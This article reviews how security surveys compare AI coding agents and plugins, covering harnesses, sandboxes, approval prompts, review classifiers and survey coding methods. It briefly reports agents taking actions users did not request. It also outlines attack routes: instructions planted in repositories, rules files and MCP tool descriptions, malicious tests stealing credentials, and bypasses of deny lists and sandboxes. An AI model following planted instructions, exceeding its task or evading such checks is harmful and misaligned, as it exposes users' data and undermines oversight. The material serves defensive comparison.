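# Security surveys of AI agent products and plugins

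## Agents, plugins and the defences being compared

An AI agent is a product in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands or browsing the web, to complete a user's task. Many companies sell agents. Some of the most widely used, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, write software, and thousands of outside developers publish plugins for them. A coding agent usually runs with the permissions of whoever started it, so an attacker who can steer the agent can access much of what that person can. Security surveys compare how well different agents and plugins guard against such attacks. The comparison is difficult because vendors build their protections in different places and use different terms for them.

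A language model on its own only produces text. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, asks for permissions and carries out its actions. The paper examines the source code of eleven agents, mostly coding agents, whose harnesses range from about 100 lines (Mini-SWE-Agent, a research tool) to around a million. Most of the defences that surveys compare are in the harness or beneath it, so two products with the same model can differ greatly in security.

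### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a user downloads an open-source repository, starts an agent in its folder and types "fix this bug". The harness has usually loaded some text before the model receives that request. Most coding agents look in the project for rules files, plain-text instructions with names such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in which a team writes down how the agent should work and what it should leave alone. In a downloaded repository, a stranger wrote those instructions. A rules file is the easiest defence to add, but it is weak because it works only if the model complies. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, call it "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave".

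Products differ in how they handle a rules file written by a stranger. Barbaste and colleagues found that Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, scans each rules file for known attack patterns and blocks the whole file if it finds a match. Pi, a deliberately minimal agent, loads rules files even from folders the user has not trusted, and its developers say they cannot protect against attacks through these files. Anthropic's Claude Code shows a dialog asking the user whether to trust a new folder, but a user who has just downloaded the repository may have little to base that decision on.

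Next the model reads source files, the bug report, the project's history and perhaps a web page about the error message. All of this arrives as text in the same context as the user's request, and the model can't reliably distinguish what the user wrote from what someone else planted. This makes indirect prompt injection possible, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads in order to redirect it. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's security testers, calls it the primary threat to coding agents and lists repositories, pull requests, git histories, rules files and responses from connected services as carriers. Some harnesses try to reduce this risk. OpenHands and Hermes wrap outside text in markers that label it as untrusted. Codex by default answers web searches from an index that OpenAI maintains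 instead of from live pages, though OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

An attacker can use hostile code without having to persuade the agent of anything. To check its fix, the agent runs the project's tests, which are programs that a stranger wrote. Without a barrier, they can reach anything the user's account can, including keys to other machines, cloud credentials, access tokens, the source code of other projects and the internet. They can also change files that the computer later runs automatically, so the intrusion continues after the session ends.

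Several defences act after the model proposes a command and before the command does any damage. The harness may first compare the command with an allow list of what it can run without asking and a deny list of what it must refuse. Hermes refuses commands that match any of twelve patterns for catastrophic actions, such as wiping a disk, even when the user has switched off the ordinary checks. These lists are limited because they compare text. Anthropic warns that a deny rule in Claude Code matches the command as written. NVIDIA adds that attackers commonly reach a forbidden tool through a permitted one, and that once a command has started another program, the application can no longer observe or control that program.

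If no list allows or forbids an action, the harness can ask for runtime approval, pausing until the user approves or refuses it. This leaves the decision to the only party who knows what the task was, although people who see many such prompts may start approving them out of habit.

Some harnesses hand part of that work to an automated classifier, typically a second model that reviews the proposed action. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those it rates as unsafe. In Codex, users can route approval requests to a reviewer agent, which checks for data theft, credential searches, lasting damage to security settings and destructive actions. If the review breaks down or times out, the action does not run. An intent check tests more specifically whether a proposed action serves the task the user gave. Wang and colleagues use "fix this bug",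 the request in the example, as a case of an instruction too vague for any automatic check to settle the borderline cases. Whether editing a deployment script is part of the fix, for instance, depends on facts the user never typed. They also point out that whatever text misled the agent's model may mislead the reviewing model too.

A sandbox limits what an agent's commands can reach while they run, so it does not depend on anyone having read the command correctly. The operating system, a container or a virtual machine enforces the limit. By default, Codex allows writing only to the project folder and temporary directories, and even there it keeps some paths read-only. These include the folder with its own configuration, because an agent's configuration can define commands that later run outside the sandbox. Sandboxes vary in strength. Many share the core of the operating system (the kernel)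 with the rest of the machine, so a flaw in the kernel can let an attacker out. NVIDIA therefore recommends full virtual machines.

Anthropic says a sandbox needs both network and file limits. Without network limits, a compromised agent could send out the keys it finds, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access. In the example, a malicious test might still read a token in the project folder, but network limits would prevent it from sending the token out. Total isolation interferes with ordinary work such as downloading software libraries, so companies allow some connections. For its own staff's use of Codex, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

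### What a plugin adds

The user may also have installed plugins, so that the agent can look up the bug in the team's issue tracker and follow the team's way of writing tests. In the broad sense, a plugin is any third-party add-on that extends an agent, though Anthropic also uses the word more narrowly for a package that may bundle several kinds of add-on. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. It may run on the user's machine or elsewhere. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. An editor extension is code that runs inside a programming editor such as Visual Studio Code. It may add to an existing agent or provide the agent itself. Barbaste and colleagues studied eleven agents, of which nine support skills and eight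 support MCP.

*On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (Hereiz, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows how these parts are used in an example task. A user asks Claude Code to add a function to a web service, write tests, run a security review and open a pull request. At first the model has only the name and description of each installed skill. One skill, on the team's conventions, matches the task, so its full instructions load and the model follows them. The model's edit then triggers a hook, a shell command that runs automatically at a fixed event, here to check the code's style. Finally, the model calls an MCP server to open the pull request. By then, third-party material has served as text that the model followed, a command that ran without the model choosing it, and a tool with access to an outside account.

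A plugin therefore carries instructions as well as code, and an attacker can use either. Even an MCP server, which is a program, comes with written descriptions of its tools for the model to read. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a malicious server's tool descriptions led an agent to expose WhatsApp messages that it could read through a different, trusted server. Skills rely even more on text. In *Context Matters* (2026), Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues collected 238,180 skills and found scripts in 44.1% of those on ClawHub, a marketplace for the agent OpenClaw, but in only 11.8% to 15.7% of those from their other sources. A scanner that looks only for malicious programs would have little to examine in most of these skills, yet their text can direct an agent to run commands with the tools it already has.

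Plugins also tend to fall outside the defences described so far. According to NVIDIA, many products sandbox only the shell commands the model issues, while hooks, locally running MCP servers and the scripts inside skills often run outside the sandbox. This makes it more important for a marketplace or a company's security staff to review plugins before users install them. The marketplace ClawHub uses the malware service VirusTotal and a detector based on a language model, while another marketplace, SkillsDirectory, applies more than 50 fixed rules. Anthropic checks connectors against listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but states that it does not security-audit any MCP server.

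Review has two gaps that no scanner can close. First, the NSA notes that an approved MCP server can often change its behaviour later without a new request for consent. Second, some plugins arrive without an installation step, because many agents load skills from the project folder and a newly downloaded repository can contain its own. Agent Skills' guide for agent developers, *How to add skills support to your agent*, recommends loading these skills only after the user has marked the folder as trusted.

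### Four questions about one defence

Anyone comparing these defences across products can ask whether each one exists, whether it is on by default, what enforces it, and whether it works. The same product can do well on some of these questions and poorly on others.

According to the source-code comparison by Barbaste and colleagues, six of the eleven agents ship with some way to sandbox commands and five have none built in. Claude Code and Codex are both among the six, so a survey that records only whether a sandbox exists would rate them the same. However, OpenAI ships Codex with the sandbox on and network access off, whereas Claude Code users have to turn the sandbox on themselves. Defaults also change quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic described Claude Code as read-only by default, asking the user before it edited files or ran commands. By late November, interactive sessions in the terminal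 and in Visual Studio Code started in auto mode, with the classifier reviewing actions instead, so a survey that was accurate in the summer could have been out of date by winter.

How reliably a rule such as "stay inside this folder" is enforced depends on what enforces it. If the rule is written in a rules file, it works only as far as the model complies. In Claude Code's manual mode, the application enforces it by asking the user for approval, but Anthropic points out that a shell command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. In a sandbox, the operating system enforces the rule for every program the command starts. Researchers call these enforcement layers and rank them by reliability.

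None of this shows whether the defence works. A sandbox can have a vulnerability, and an approval prompt doesn't protect users who click through it. Surveyors sometimes treat the existence of a defence as evidence that it is effective. Wang and colleagues examined 21 products, mainly through public documentation, and found configurable access boundaries in 16, runtime approval in 15 and written policies in 14. They take this convergence as evidence that human involvement is the more reliable foundation. That may be true, but the counts only measure what vendors ship, and vendors could have chosen approval prompts because they are easy to build.

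Most disagreements between surveys arise because they answer different questions of the four. The two sets of figures on malicious skills can both be correct, although they appear to conflict more sharply than any others in the field. Marketplaces' own scanners flag 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. These figures show that a review exists and how often it raises an alarm. Holzbauer and colleagues tested whether the alarms were meaningful by examining 2,887 pairings of a flagged skill with the repository around it. The repository still looked suspicious in 15 of them, or 0.52%, which is a share of alarms and not of all skills.

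Vendors' documentation is useful mostly for finding out whether a defence exists and whether it is on by default. Source code and vulnerability records help show what enforces it. To learn whether it works, researchers need attack tests, scans of real plugins with the results checked by hand, and records of how people respond to approval prompts.

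## Building categories and rules that fit every product

Before surveyors can compare agents, they have to decide when two products have the same defence. One vendor may call a container on its own servers a "sandbox", while another may use the word for a setting that users must find and switch on. Surveyors settle such cases with a coding scheme, a set of written categories and rules for turning facts about each product into comparable entries. Two schemes from 2026 divide the field in very different ways.

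### Sorting defences by what people do

Wang and colleagues derived their scheme from 59 academic papers, 26 security add-ons and their 21 products, with a cut-off in April 2026. They include a defence only if a person takes part in a security decision. Writing a rule or approving a command qualifies, and so does typing the task itself if the system later checks the agent's actions against it. The scheme has five categories, each with several dimensions for the coder to record, 27 in total.

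| Category | What the person does | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Policy specification | Writes rules for the agent | Author, granularity, enforcement, format, when the rules become fixed |
| Trust and data labelling | Marks data, tools or agents as trusted or untrusted | Object of the label, type of label, how it spreads, who assigns it, enforcement, completeness |
| Runtime approval | Allows or refuses an action before it runs | Object of the approval, granularity, trigger, possible answers, measures against fatigue, information on screen |
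| Scope configuration | Sets limits on files, tools and networks | Object of the limit, form of the setting, granularity, enforcement layer, default, mutability |
| Intent anchoring | States the task and does nothing more | Source of the intent, method of detecting departures, timing, user's awareness |

Most of the information is in the dimensions. The author of a policy may be an end user, a developer, an administrator, a security expert or a language model. Granularity ranges from one switch for a whole class of actions to a condition on a single parameter. A default is open if everything works until the user restricts it, closed if nothing works until the user allows it, and partial in between. Mutability is whether a limit can change during a session. Some virtual machines keep the limits they started with, whereas "always allow" buttons let limits only widen. Wang and colleagues call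 this second pattern expand-only and found it to be the most common in products.

Separate dimensions also show which values go together, which a list with one yes or no per category would not. End users mostly write rules in ordinary language and so depend on the model to follow them. Developers and administrators supply the rules that a program applies mechanically, in formats that many users could not write.

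Trust labelling is the least familiar category, because Wang and colleagues found it only in research. Such a system might mark a web page as untrusted, carry the mark over to whatever the agent derives from the page, and prevent marked material from triggering a sensitive action. The intent check, which they call intent anchoring, overlaps with other categories. TaskShield, a research prototype, uses a model to check each step against the user's task. Wang and colleagues classify it as intent anchoring but concede that it resembles runtime approval with a model as the approver. Without a written rule for such cases, two coders will classify the same defence differently.

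### Seventeen mechanisms and four root causes

Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, classified research papers instead of products. The subject is execution security, meaning what happens once an agent's decision reaches the operating system. Rashidi gathered 39 papers from 2023 to 2026, checked the title, authors and main claim of each against its abstract page, and put each paper in exactly one of 17 categories according to its main mechanism. Rashidi then traced most of the categories to four root causes:

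- Mixed input: nothing in a model's design separates instructions from other text, such as a web page or a tool's description.
- Stale approval: a system checks a permission, a file or a plugin once and trusts it indefinitely, although any of them can change afterwards.
- Unintended use: a rule settles whether the agent may take a type of action, but not whether the user's task calls for it now.
- Home-made attacks: researchers test a defence against attacks they devised themselves, while real deployments fail in other ways.

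In the table, brackets mark a root cause that Rashidi considers secondary for the category.

| Category | Papers | Root causes |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation architectures | 5 | None |
| Escape and adversarial benchmarks | 6 | Home-made attacks |
| Access control and capability models | 6 | Stale approval, unintended use |
| Fragility of policy enforcement | 2 | Home-made attacks (unintended use) |
| State that changes between check and use | 2 | Stale approval |
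| MCP threats and defences | 4 | Mixed input (stale approval) |
| Systems-security framing | 2 | None |
| Comparison of harnesses | 1 | Home-made attacks |
| Identity and delegation of credentials | 2 | Mixed input |
| Execution records and auditing | 1 | (Stale approval, unintended use) |
| Control of outgoing network traffic | 1 | Unintended use (mixed input) |
| Static analysis of agent-written code | 1 | Home-made attacks |
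| Measurement of unrequested actions | 1 | Unintended use |
| Packaging of skills and plugins | 1 | Mixed input, stale approval |
| Foundations of prompt injection | 2 | Mixed input |
| Foundations of jailbreaking | 1 | None |
| Agents' awareness of risk | 1 | (Unintended use) |

Isolation has no root cause in the table because a sandbox limits the damage whatever the cause. Home-made attacks are a flaw in research method, as Rashidi acknowledges, so a surveyor cannot code a product for them. A surveyor can turn the remaining causes into questions about a product, such as whether it rechecks a plugin after an update.

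Rashidi assigned these labels to whole categories, and each paper inherited its category's label, which produced some odd results. Rashidi also divided the categories into those that propose defences and those that measure how well defences hold. MCP-Guard, for example, is a system for detecting attacks that come through MCP, but it was listed as a measurement because Rashidi classed the whole MCP category that way.

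Rashidi found five gaps across the categories. No paper in the collection tests isolation and access control against the same attacks, so a reader cannot learn whether one can replace the other. Designers of defences do not retest them with bypasses that other researchers have documented, although the ShellSieve study found 69.0% to 98.6% of 1,709 real deny lists to be fragile, depending on the class of bypass. Researchers who study stale file checks and researchers who study poisoned MCP tool descriptions do not cite each other, although both groups study things that can change after a check. Designers of access control assume that whoever wrote the policy made no mistakes. Finally, none of these designers deals with harmless but unrequested actions. One study in the collection measured the rate of such actions in Claude Code at 0.0% when the prompt stated what the agent was authorised to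 do and 17.1% when it did not.

The evidence for these gaps is mostly missing citations and missing shared tests within 39 papers, and Rashidi accepts that work outside those papers may fill some of them. The lack of shared tests is the most serious gap for anyone comparing products, because without them a surveyor has no basis for deciding how many points a sandbox should earn relative to a good permission system.

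### What each kind of list leaves out

Some works appear in both schemes under different headings. Wang and colleagues place Agent-Sentry, a research system that compares an agent's actions with records of earlier runs, under intent anchoring, while Rashidi places it under execution records. IsolateGPT, which separates the apps that an agent uses, falls under both runtime approval and scope configuration in one scheme and under isolation in the other. Each placement is reasonable, but because the headings differ, readers cannot add up or compare category counts from the two surveys.

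Security staff often start from a list of risks instead. The best known is the Top 10 for language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. Rashidi notes that it includes excessive agency and unbounded use of resources. Such a list is useful for remembering what can go wrong, but it is a poor basis for comparing products. A vendor could address excessive agency with a sandbox, with approval prompts or by giving the agent fewer tools, and all three would count as "covered". One sandbox also reduces several risks, so a count of covered risks can include the same defence more than once.

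Wang and colleagues count only defences that involve a person, so a product with strong automatic protection could look poorly defended. Claude Code in auto mode, for example, screens web pages and tool results for planted instructions, which fits none of their five categories. The rule is also hard to apply consistently. Wang and colleagues credit Manus, a general-purpose agent, with scope configuration for a virtual machine, even though Manus sets up the machine automatically.

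In Rashidi's scheme, the size of a category reflects how much researchers have published, not how much risk users face. The category for the packaging of skills and plugins contains only one paper, despite the huge number of skills in circulation.

### Enforcement layers

Wang and colleagues use one scale of enforcement for policies and another for limits, which together roughly rank enforcement from weakest to strongest. The weakest layer is the model's own compliance with a rules file, followed by a second model that checks the first. Next are checks in the application's own code, such as a deny list, which can fail through a bug or a successful injection. Framework checks, for example in a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers, rank slightly higher. Above these are operating system restrictions, which an attacker needs a flaw in the operating system to defeat, and containers and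 virtual machines, which an attacker needs a way to escape. Wang and colleagues put cloud platforms at the top, where the provider's access rules determine what the agent's credentials can do.

A surveyor who records only that a product "has a policy" misses how the policy is enforced. Suppose a user wants the agent never to read a project's password files. In Claude Code, the user can write that rule in CLAUDE.md, which relies on the model to comply. In Codex, the user can put the same rule in a permission profile, a beta feature that OpenAI's *Permissions* explains, and the sandbox then blocks every command run inside it from reading those files. Both products would get a yes for policy specification. Claude Code also has stronger options, so the surveyor needs a separate entry for each layer. Wang and colleagues list 14 policy mechanisms for products and count five that rely on the model's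 compliance.

The ladder has weaknesses. It ranks layers by how hard they are to bypass when set up correctly, but a sandbox that lets commands run unprotected whenever it fails to start is not strong on any rung. The layers also protect different things, and a cloud provider's access rules cannot stop an agent from deleting files on a laptop. Wang and colleagues put containers and virtual machines on the same rung, although containers, unlike virtual machines, share the host's kernel.

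They also rate Claude Code's deny list differently on two scales. On their scale for policies, it is a "deterministic engine", which ranks fairly high because code applies it without consulting a model. On their scale for limits, it is in the group that is easiest to bypass. Both ratings are defensible because the scales measure different things. A coder could record separately whether a check runs every time and what an attacker would need to defeat it.

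### One entry for one configuration

A product's name is too coarse a unit for assigning categories. Wang and colleagues count 14 of 21 products (67%) as having policy specification. But the 14 product rows in their table of every such mechanism name only 11 products, because Claude Code has three rows and Cursor, a programming editor with a built-in agent, has two. Their text mentions a twelfth product, Devin. If the count of 14 came from the rows, the true share is 52% to 57%.

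They also describe Codex's default boundary as a network-isolated container in one passage and as an operating-system sandbox in another. Each description is correct for a different version. In the cloud version, OpenAI runs the agent in containers it manages. On a user's own computer, the operating system enforces the limits.

A usable entry therefore describes one configuration: a product, version, operating system, subscription plan and mode. Changing any of these can change the answer, and the version matters even when a feature keeps its name. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) described a Linux sandbox that combined two kernel features, Landlock and seccomp. OpenAI has since built the Linux sandbox on Bubblewrap and seccomp. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that version 0.150.0 made the sandbox fail closed on Linux and Windows,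 so that it blocks denied paths instead of allowing them.

The operating system matters because Codex has a sandbox for native Windows, whereas Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists only macOS, Linux and WSL2 (which runs Linux inside Windows) for Claude Code's built-in sandbox. The plan also mattered for part of 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, while Enterprise and API customers still had to choose it.

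According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, most of that difference disappears from version 2.1.283 onwards, with some exceptions. Scripted runs start in manual mode unless their owner sets another one, and so do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Anthropic can also temporarily switch off auto mode from its own servers, so even a complete description of the configuration may not be enough to determine the answer.

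A survey entry also needs a date. Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code has seven dated entries from 30 October to 10 November 2026, and six of them describe changes to permissions or access. Three operating systems, two kinds of plan and three modes make 18 configurations of one product, too many to code at that pace. A practical solution is to choose one reference configuration for all products and add entries only where another configuration would be coded differently.

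### As shipped, hardened or managed

Surveyors also have to decide whose settings they are judging. Ju571nK (2026), a pseudonymous security writer, separates three postures and gives a checklist for each.

The first checklist covers the product as shipped. The coder checks whether the agent asks before it acts, whether the operating-system sandbox is on, whether the network is closed, whether a downloaded project can apply its own configuration, and whether files with secrets are protected.

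The second posture covers a product that a careful user has hardened. The coder checks how tightly the user can set the sandbox, the list of permitted websites and the deny rules. The user may also add scripts that block actions, and a good product would detect if someone altered them. This posture measures the best protection available, which many users will never set up. It is also easy to misconfigure. In Codex, the new permission profiles do not combine with the older sandbox settings, and if an old setting appears anywhere in the active configuration, Codex uses it and ignores the default profile.

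In the managed posture, an administrator sets rules that users cannot undo. *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (Vaughan, 2026) shows how a company can stop its developers from turning off Codex's approvals or removing its sandbox. Administrators can also disable Claude Code's auto mode. Ju571nK warns that a managed policy protects little if it is in a file the user can edit, so the coder has to check where the product stores it.

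Ju571nK's piece rates no products, and all the real failures it describes come from Google's Antigravity, so it works better as a checklist than as evidence about the market. It also has no separate posture for a user who has weakened the settings. Many real installations may fit that description, because limits often only widen.

### Coding what the documents do not settle

For each defence in each configuration, four values cover most cases. "On by default" means it works without any action by the user. "Optional" means someone has to switch it on. "Documented as absent" means the vendor says the product lacks it, or publishes a complete list that leaves it out. "Undocumented" means the coder's sources do not settle the question. The coder should also save the sentence that supports each entry and the date they read it, so that others can check the judgement.

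Undocumented defences are easy to confuse with absent ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that products may contain defences that vendors have not disclosed, but they calculate each adoption rate by dividing the number of products with a known mechanism by all 21 products, so a product whose status is unknown is counted as lacking the mechanism.

When some products are undocumented, a survey can report the share that have a defence as a range. In an invented survey of 21 products, 14 have the defence, 4 lack it and 3 are undocumented. The share is 14/21, or 67%, if all three undocumented products lack the defence, and 17/21, or 81%, if all three have it. The true share lies within that range, provided the other 18 entries are correct. Dropping the undocumented products would give 14/18, or 78%, but that figure is accurate only if they have the defence about as often as the documented ones.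 They may have it less often, since vendors have good reason to advertise their defences.

The range also limits comparisons between defences. If another defence were present in 16 of the 21 products, with no unknowns, its share would be 76%. That falls inside the range of 67% to 81%, so it would be unclear which defence was more common. The range reflects only missing information about these 21 products. It is not a confidence interval and does not estimate how common the defence is in products outside the survey.

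### Measuring whether coders agree

Even good rules leave room for judgement, so careful surveyors have two people code the same products independently. The simplest measure is the share of products on which the two agree. It makes the coding look better than it is, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

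A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders judge whether each of 20 products has a sandbox. Both say yes for 8 products and both say no for 7. Only the first coder says yes for 3 products, and only the second does for the other 2. They agree on 15 of 20, so observed agreement is 0.75.

The first coder said yes to 11 of the 20 products (0.55) and the second to 10 (0.50). If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes with probability 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.275 and both would say no with probability 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.225, so chance agreement is 0.275 + 0.225 = 0.50. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50, which means the coders achieved half of the possible improvement over chance.

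With so few products, that figure is very uncertain. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.12 to 0.88. Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when nearly all products have the same value. If both coders said yes to 18 of the 20 products and disagreed on the other two, with each coder saying yes to one, they would agree on 90% of products, but chance agreement would be 0.905 and kappa slightly below zero. Surveys of agents will often have this problem because some defences are nearly universal and others are very rare. Publishing the four counts along with kappa lets readers see when this has happened.

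In Wang and colleagues' survey, two researchers independently coded a random 20% of the papers and products, then reconciled their notes into the final categories. One researcher coded the remaining 80%, and the other spot-checked the work. The paper reports no kappa or other agreement figure. The first stage could not have supplied a useful one, because the researchers were still inventing the categories. It also covered only 16 of the 80 papers and products, and perhaps four of those 16 were products. To test the finished scheme, two people would have to apply it separately to products that neither had used to build it.

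Rashidi doesn't mention a second coder but publishes the classification of every paper, so anyone can dispute an entry. Rashidi also supplies a program that recalculates the totals from these classifications, which guards against arithmetic errors but can't show whether a paper is in the right category. In one passage, Rashidi still mistakenly gives the number of categories with more than one root cause as nine, while the table shows six.

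### Coding Codex, Claude Code and Aider

The rules are easier to judge with examples. The reference configuration is an interactive terminal session on macOS or Linux in November 2026, on an individual paid plan, in a version-controlled folder, with default settings. Aider is an open-source coding agent that runs in the terminal. The enforcement layer is in brackets.

| Defence | Codex | Claude Code | Aider |
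|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox around commands | On by default (operating system) | Optional (operating system) | Documented as absent |
| Network closed to commands | On by default (operating system) | Optional (operating system) | Documented as absent |
| Approval by the user | On by default (application) | Optional (application) | Undocumented |
| Automatic review of actions | Optional (second model) | On by default (second model) | Undocumented |
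| Settings that an administrator can lock | Optional | Optional | Undocumented |

The sandbox entry for Codex is simple except for its date, because OpenAI's page is undated. The page describes the option "--full-auto", which let the agent work without approval prompts, as deprecated. According to Vaughan, OpenAI deprecated it in version 0.128.0 and removed it in an early build of 0.152.0. The page therefore probably describes a version between those two, and a coder should check for later changes before recording it as the state in November.

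Codex reads files, edits them and runs commands inside the project folder without asking, and it asks the user when it needs to go further. Approval therefore counts as on by default, with a note that it applies at the edge of the sandbox. Wang and colleagues classify Codex as closed by default, which they define as denying every action until the user configures it. That is true of network access but not of access to project files, so it is better to code the two separately.

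Two careful coders could disagree about how to classify user approval in Claude Code. In auto mode, approval seems "optional" because the user has to switch to manual mode to approve ordinary actions. But the user still sees prompts when a rule tells Claude Code to ask, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. For the table, coders judge what happens to an ordinary action and record exceptions in a note.

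Whether the automatic review counts as an intent check depends on how Anthropic describes it. Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in the last week of March 2026 and said it blocked destructive or suspicious actions, which describes a check for danger. In August, Anthropic said auto mode also checks whether actions match the user's intent, which meets the definition of an intent check. Wang and colleagues found no intent checks in any product as of April. Their entry for Claude Code is defensible under the March description but wrong under the August one, even if the classifier changed little in between.

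The Codex reviewer, which receives only approval requests, is a borderline case. For high-risk actions, it considers whether the user has sufficiently authorised them. A survey would need a rule on whether this partial test counts.

The entries for Aider are second-hand. Wang and colleagues, citing Aider's website, report that it has no sandbox and record no other limit on its commands. The network entry is inferred from this. They also list no approval mechanism, but their table includes only the mechanisms they found, so Aider may have one that they missed. The approval entry should therefore be "undocumented" until someone checks Aider's manual.

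## What surveys of public documentation find

Outsiders learn about a commercial agent mostly from its vendor's manuals, security pages, blog posts and system cards (reports on how the vendor tested a model or product for safety). These documents take little effort to read and cover closed products as well as open ones. Two large surveys rely almost entirely on them, one to measure how much vendors disclose about their agents and the other to count the defences that vendors ship.

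### Choosing and describing 30 agents

Staufer, Feng and colleagues published *The 2025 AI Agent Index* in February 2026 and revised it in May. It describes 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. To find candidates, they queried the research modes of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which produced 95 names. They then compared the list with other directories and consulted two experts on the Chinese market.

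An agent qualified if it could work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own toward a broad goal, change things in its environment, and handle loosely specified tasks. It also needed some sign of importance, such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion, and had to be a public product that works off the shelf for general tasks.

The last condition removed most coding agents. The team considered Cursor, Devin and Aider but left them out. Claude Code and Codex stayed in because people can use them for general tasks by having them write code. Of the 30 agents, 12 are chat products, 5 operate a browser or device, and 13 are enterprise platforms for building agents that do office work. The Index is therefore a better guide to office and consumer agents than to programming tools.

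The team filled in 45 fields for each agent, from price and place of incorporation to sandboxing and outside testing, for a total of 1,350 entries. Seven of the researchers divided the work by field, so the same person judged a given field for every agent. A second person reviewed each entry, and the two disagreed on 37 of them (2.7%). Two people coding independently would probably have disagreed more often, because a reviewer who sees an existing answer is more likely to agree with it. The researchers also used GPT-5.2 to search for errors and checked its suggestions by hand.

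The team ran no experiments and read the documentation, not the code, even for the seven agents with an open-source harness. They wrote "None found" where they found no public information and "None" where they confirmed that something was absent.

On 12 December 2025, the team sent each company its draft entries and asked for corrections by 11 January. Only 23% responded, and the team received substantive comments on 4 of the 30 agents. Most entries are therefore an outsider's reading that the company neither corrected nor confirmed.

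### Sandboxing, evaluations and outside testing

Staufer and colleagues found far more information about what agents can do than about how safely they do it.

| What the public documents contain | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| No guardrails of any kind | 9 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| No internal safety results | 25 |
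| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| Third-party testing | 3 |
| A bug bounty or a way to report vulnerabilities | 18 |

The nine agents with a sandbox are mostly command-line tools and browser agents. This count includes sandboxes that are off by default. For example, the team's sample entry for Claude Code describes its sandbox and gives the command that turns it on. Seven of the 13 enterprise platforms describe guardrails that customers can set up but no sandbox.

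The count of safety tests depends on whether a test of the model counts as a test of the agent. Staufer and colleagues credit four agents with their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. But in a case study in the same paper, they credit only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. One possible reason is that the entry for Claude Code cites the system card of Opus 4.5, a model that Claude Code can run, although the team's guide told annotators not to count tests of a model alone. An annotator who applied that rule strictly might find only two or three agents with their own system cards.

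The same ambiguity may explain why the two figures for third-party testing, 23 and 3, add up to four fewer than the 30 agents. Claude Code's entry cites an outside benchmark of the model, but Claude Code is not among the three agents with documented testing. However one classifies such cases, most of the 30 agents have no published safety test of their own. This matters most for agents that act with little supervision. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the agents have the highest levels of autonomy, and vendors disclose safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them.

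Eight of the 45 fields concern safety and evaluation, and the team found no information for 135 of the 240 entries in those fields (56%). The share of missing entries was highest for enterprise platforms (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat products (44%). The order of the first two depends on the version. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, which reported the February version, put browser agents first at 64% and enterprise platforms second at 63%.

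Between February and May, the number of entries without information rose from 198 to 227, and the number of agents with known security incidents or concerns rose from five to eight. Both versions describe the agents as of the same day, so the changes come from new evidence or judgements, not new products. Differences of a few percentage points between groups of agents are too small to interpret.

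A product that discloses little about safety may still be well protected. Manus and Moonshot AI had the least safety information in the Index, with one of eight fields filled. Yet Wang and colleagues report that Manus runs in an isolated virtual machine in the cloud, which is near the top of their ranking of enforcement layers.

The first edition of the Index is only roughly comparable with the new one. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) covered 67 agents as of the end of 2024, with 33 fields for each and a response rate of 36%. It found a public safety policy for 13 agents (19.4%), internal safety evaluations for 5 (7.5%) and external ones for 6 (9%). The new edition found references to a safety framework for 15 of 30 agents (50%) and disclosed internal results for 5 (17%).

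Those higher shares do not show that vendors have become more open. The first edition included 18 academic projects, while the second selected for large companies and widely used products, which are more likely to have a formal policy. Only nine fields are the same in both editions. Staufer and colleagues attribute their lower response rate to the loss of the academic groups, which had answered readily.

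### Which defences 21 products ship

Wang and colleagues looked at which of their five kinds of defence each product has. They did the same for the security add-ons they surveyed, which include scanners for MCP servers and tools that block dangerous commands.

| Category | Products (of 21) | Add-ons (of 26) | Papers (of 59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope configuration | 16 (76%) | 6 | 4 |
| Runtime approval | 15 (71%) | 4 | 5 |
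| Policy specification | 14 (67%) | 8 | 13 |
| Trust and data labelling | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Intent anchoring | 0 | 0 | 5 |

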